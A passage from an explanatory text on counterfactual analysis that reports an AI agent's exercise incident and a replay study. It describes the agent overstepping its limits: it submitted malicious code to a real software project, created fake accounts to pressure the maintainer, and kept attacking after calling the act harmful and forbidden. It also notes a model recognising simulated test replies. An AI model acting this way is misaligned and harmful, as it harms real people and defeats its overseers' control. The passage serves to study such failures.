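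The method also relies on correct transition probabilities, which researchers must estimate from records, with all the problems described above. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that their algorithm always finds the best explanation under the model, but the proof does not show that a real patient would have improved. They tested the algorithm on artificial data and on real data from cognitive behavioural therapy.

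### Replaying a language-model agent's log

The difference between reading a record and testing an alternative matters just as much for agents that use language models. These agents read their task and the results so far, choose an action such as running a command, and repeat this many times.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set agents a cybersecurity exercise. An agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, found from an investigation of the runs that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122.

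The log of the attack recorded the model's actions and showed that it called the people it targeted "personas". This suggested that it attacked because it took them for characters in the exercise. But the log couldn't show whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person.

AISI (2026) published a further investigation in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The accompanying technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, explains how they tested this idea:

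1. Take the log up to the moment before the model submitted the malicious code, and condense it into a summary. Agents on long tasks routinely continue from such summaries, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.
2. Add facts to the summary, for example that the maintainer is a real person with no connection to the exercise.
3. Let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A separate program without internet access makes up realistic replies to its commands, based on the original logs.
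4. Record whether the model continues the attack.
5. Separately, ask the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allows it.

The researchers varied the number of added facts and chose them at random from those that were compatible with each other. After about four, the model said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and was not allowed. But when it resumed the task, it continued to attack:

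| Added to the summary | Runs in which Mythos 5 continued the attack |
|---|---|
| 16 facts | All observed runs |
| The same 16 facts and a section saying not to attack | 3 of 25 |

A lack of information about the maintainer is therefore not enough to explain the attack. The researchers added the instruction not to attack while keeping the 16 facts the same, so they could see that the instruction had a large effect. The model's answers to direct questions would have explained its behaviour poorly, since it often did what it had just called harmful.

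Järviniemi and colleagues changed the situation to see which action the language model would choose, as with a counterfactual state. Because a language model's choices are partly random, they compared how often it attacked over many runs instead of comparing a single pair of paths.

The researchers could not tell from the replay why the model disregarded information it had. They suspect that training favoured completing the task, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence for this relatively indirect.

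The summary also restored the earlier state only approximately, because it left out much of the original log. The added facts sometimes contradicted other statements in the summary. An instruction not to attack would normally come from the user or the developer, and the model might have obeyed it more consistently if it had come from one of them.

The made-up replies could also affect the result. Unlike the highway car, which reacts only to its 25 numbers, a language model may notice that it is in a simulation and act differently. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results for this reason. In a separate set of simulated exercises, that model said in 89% of runs that the replies to its commands were fabricated.
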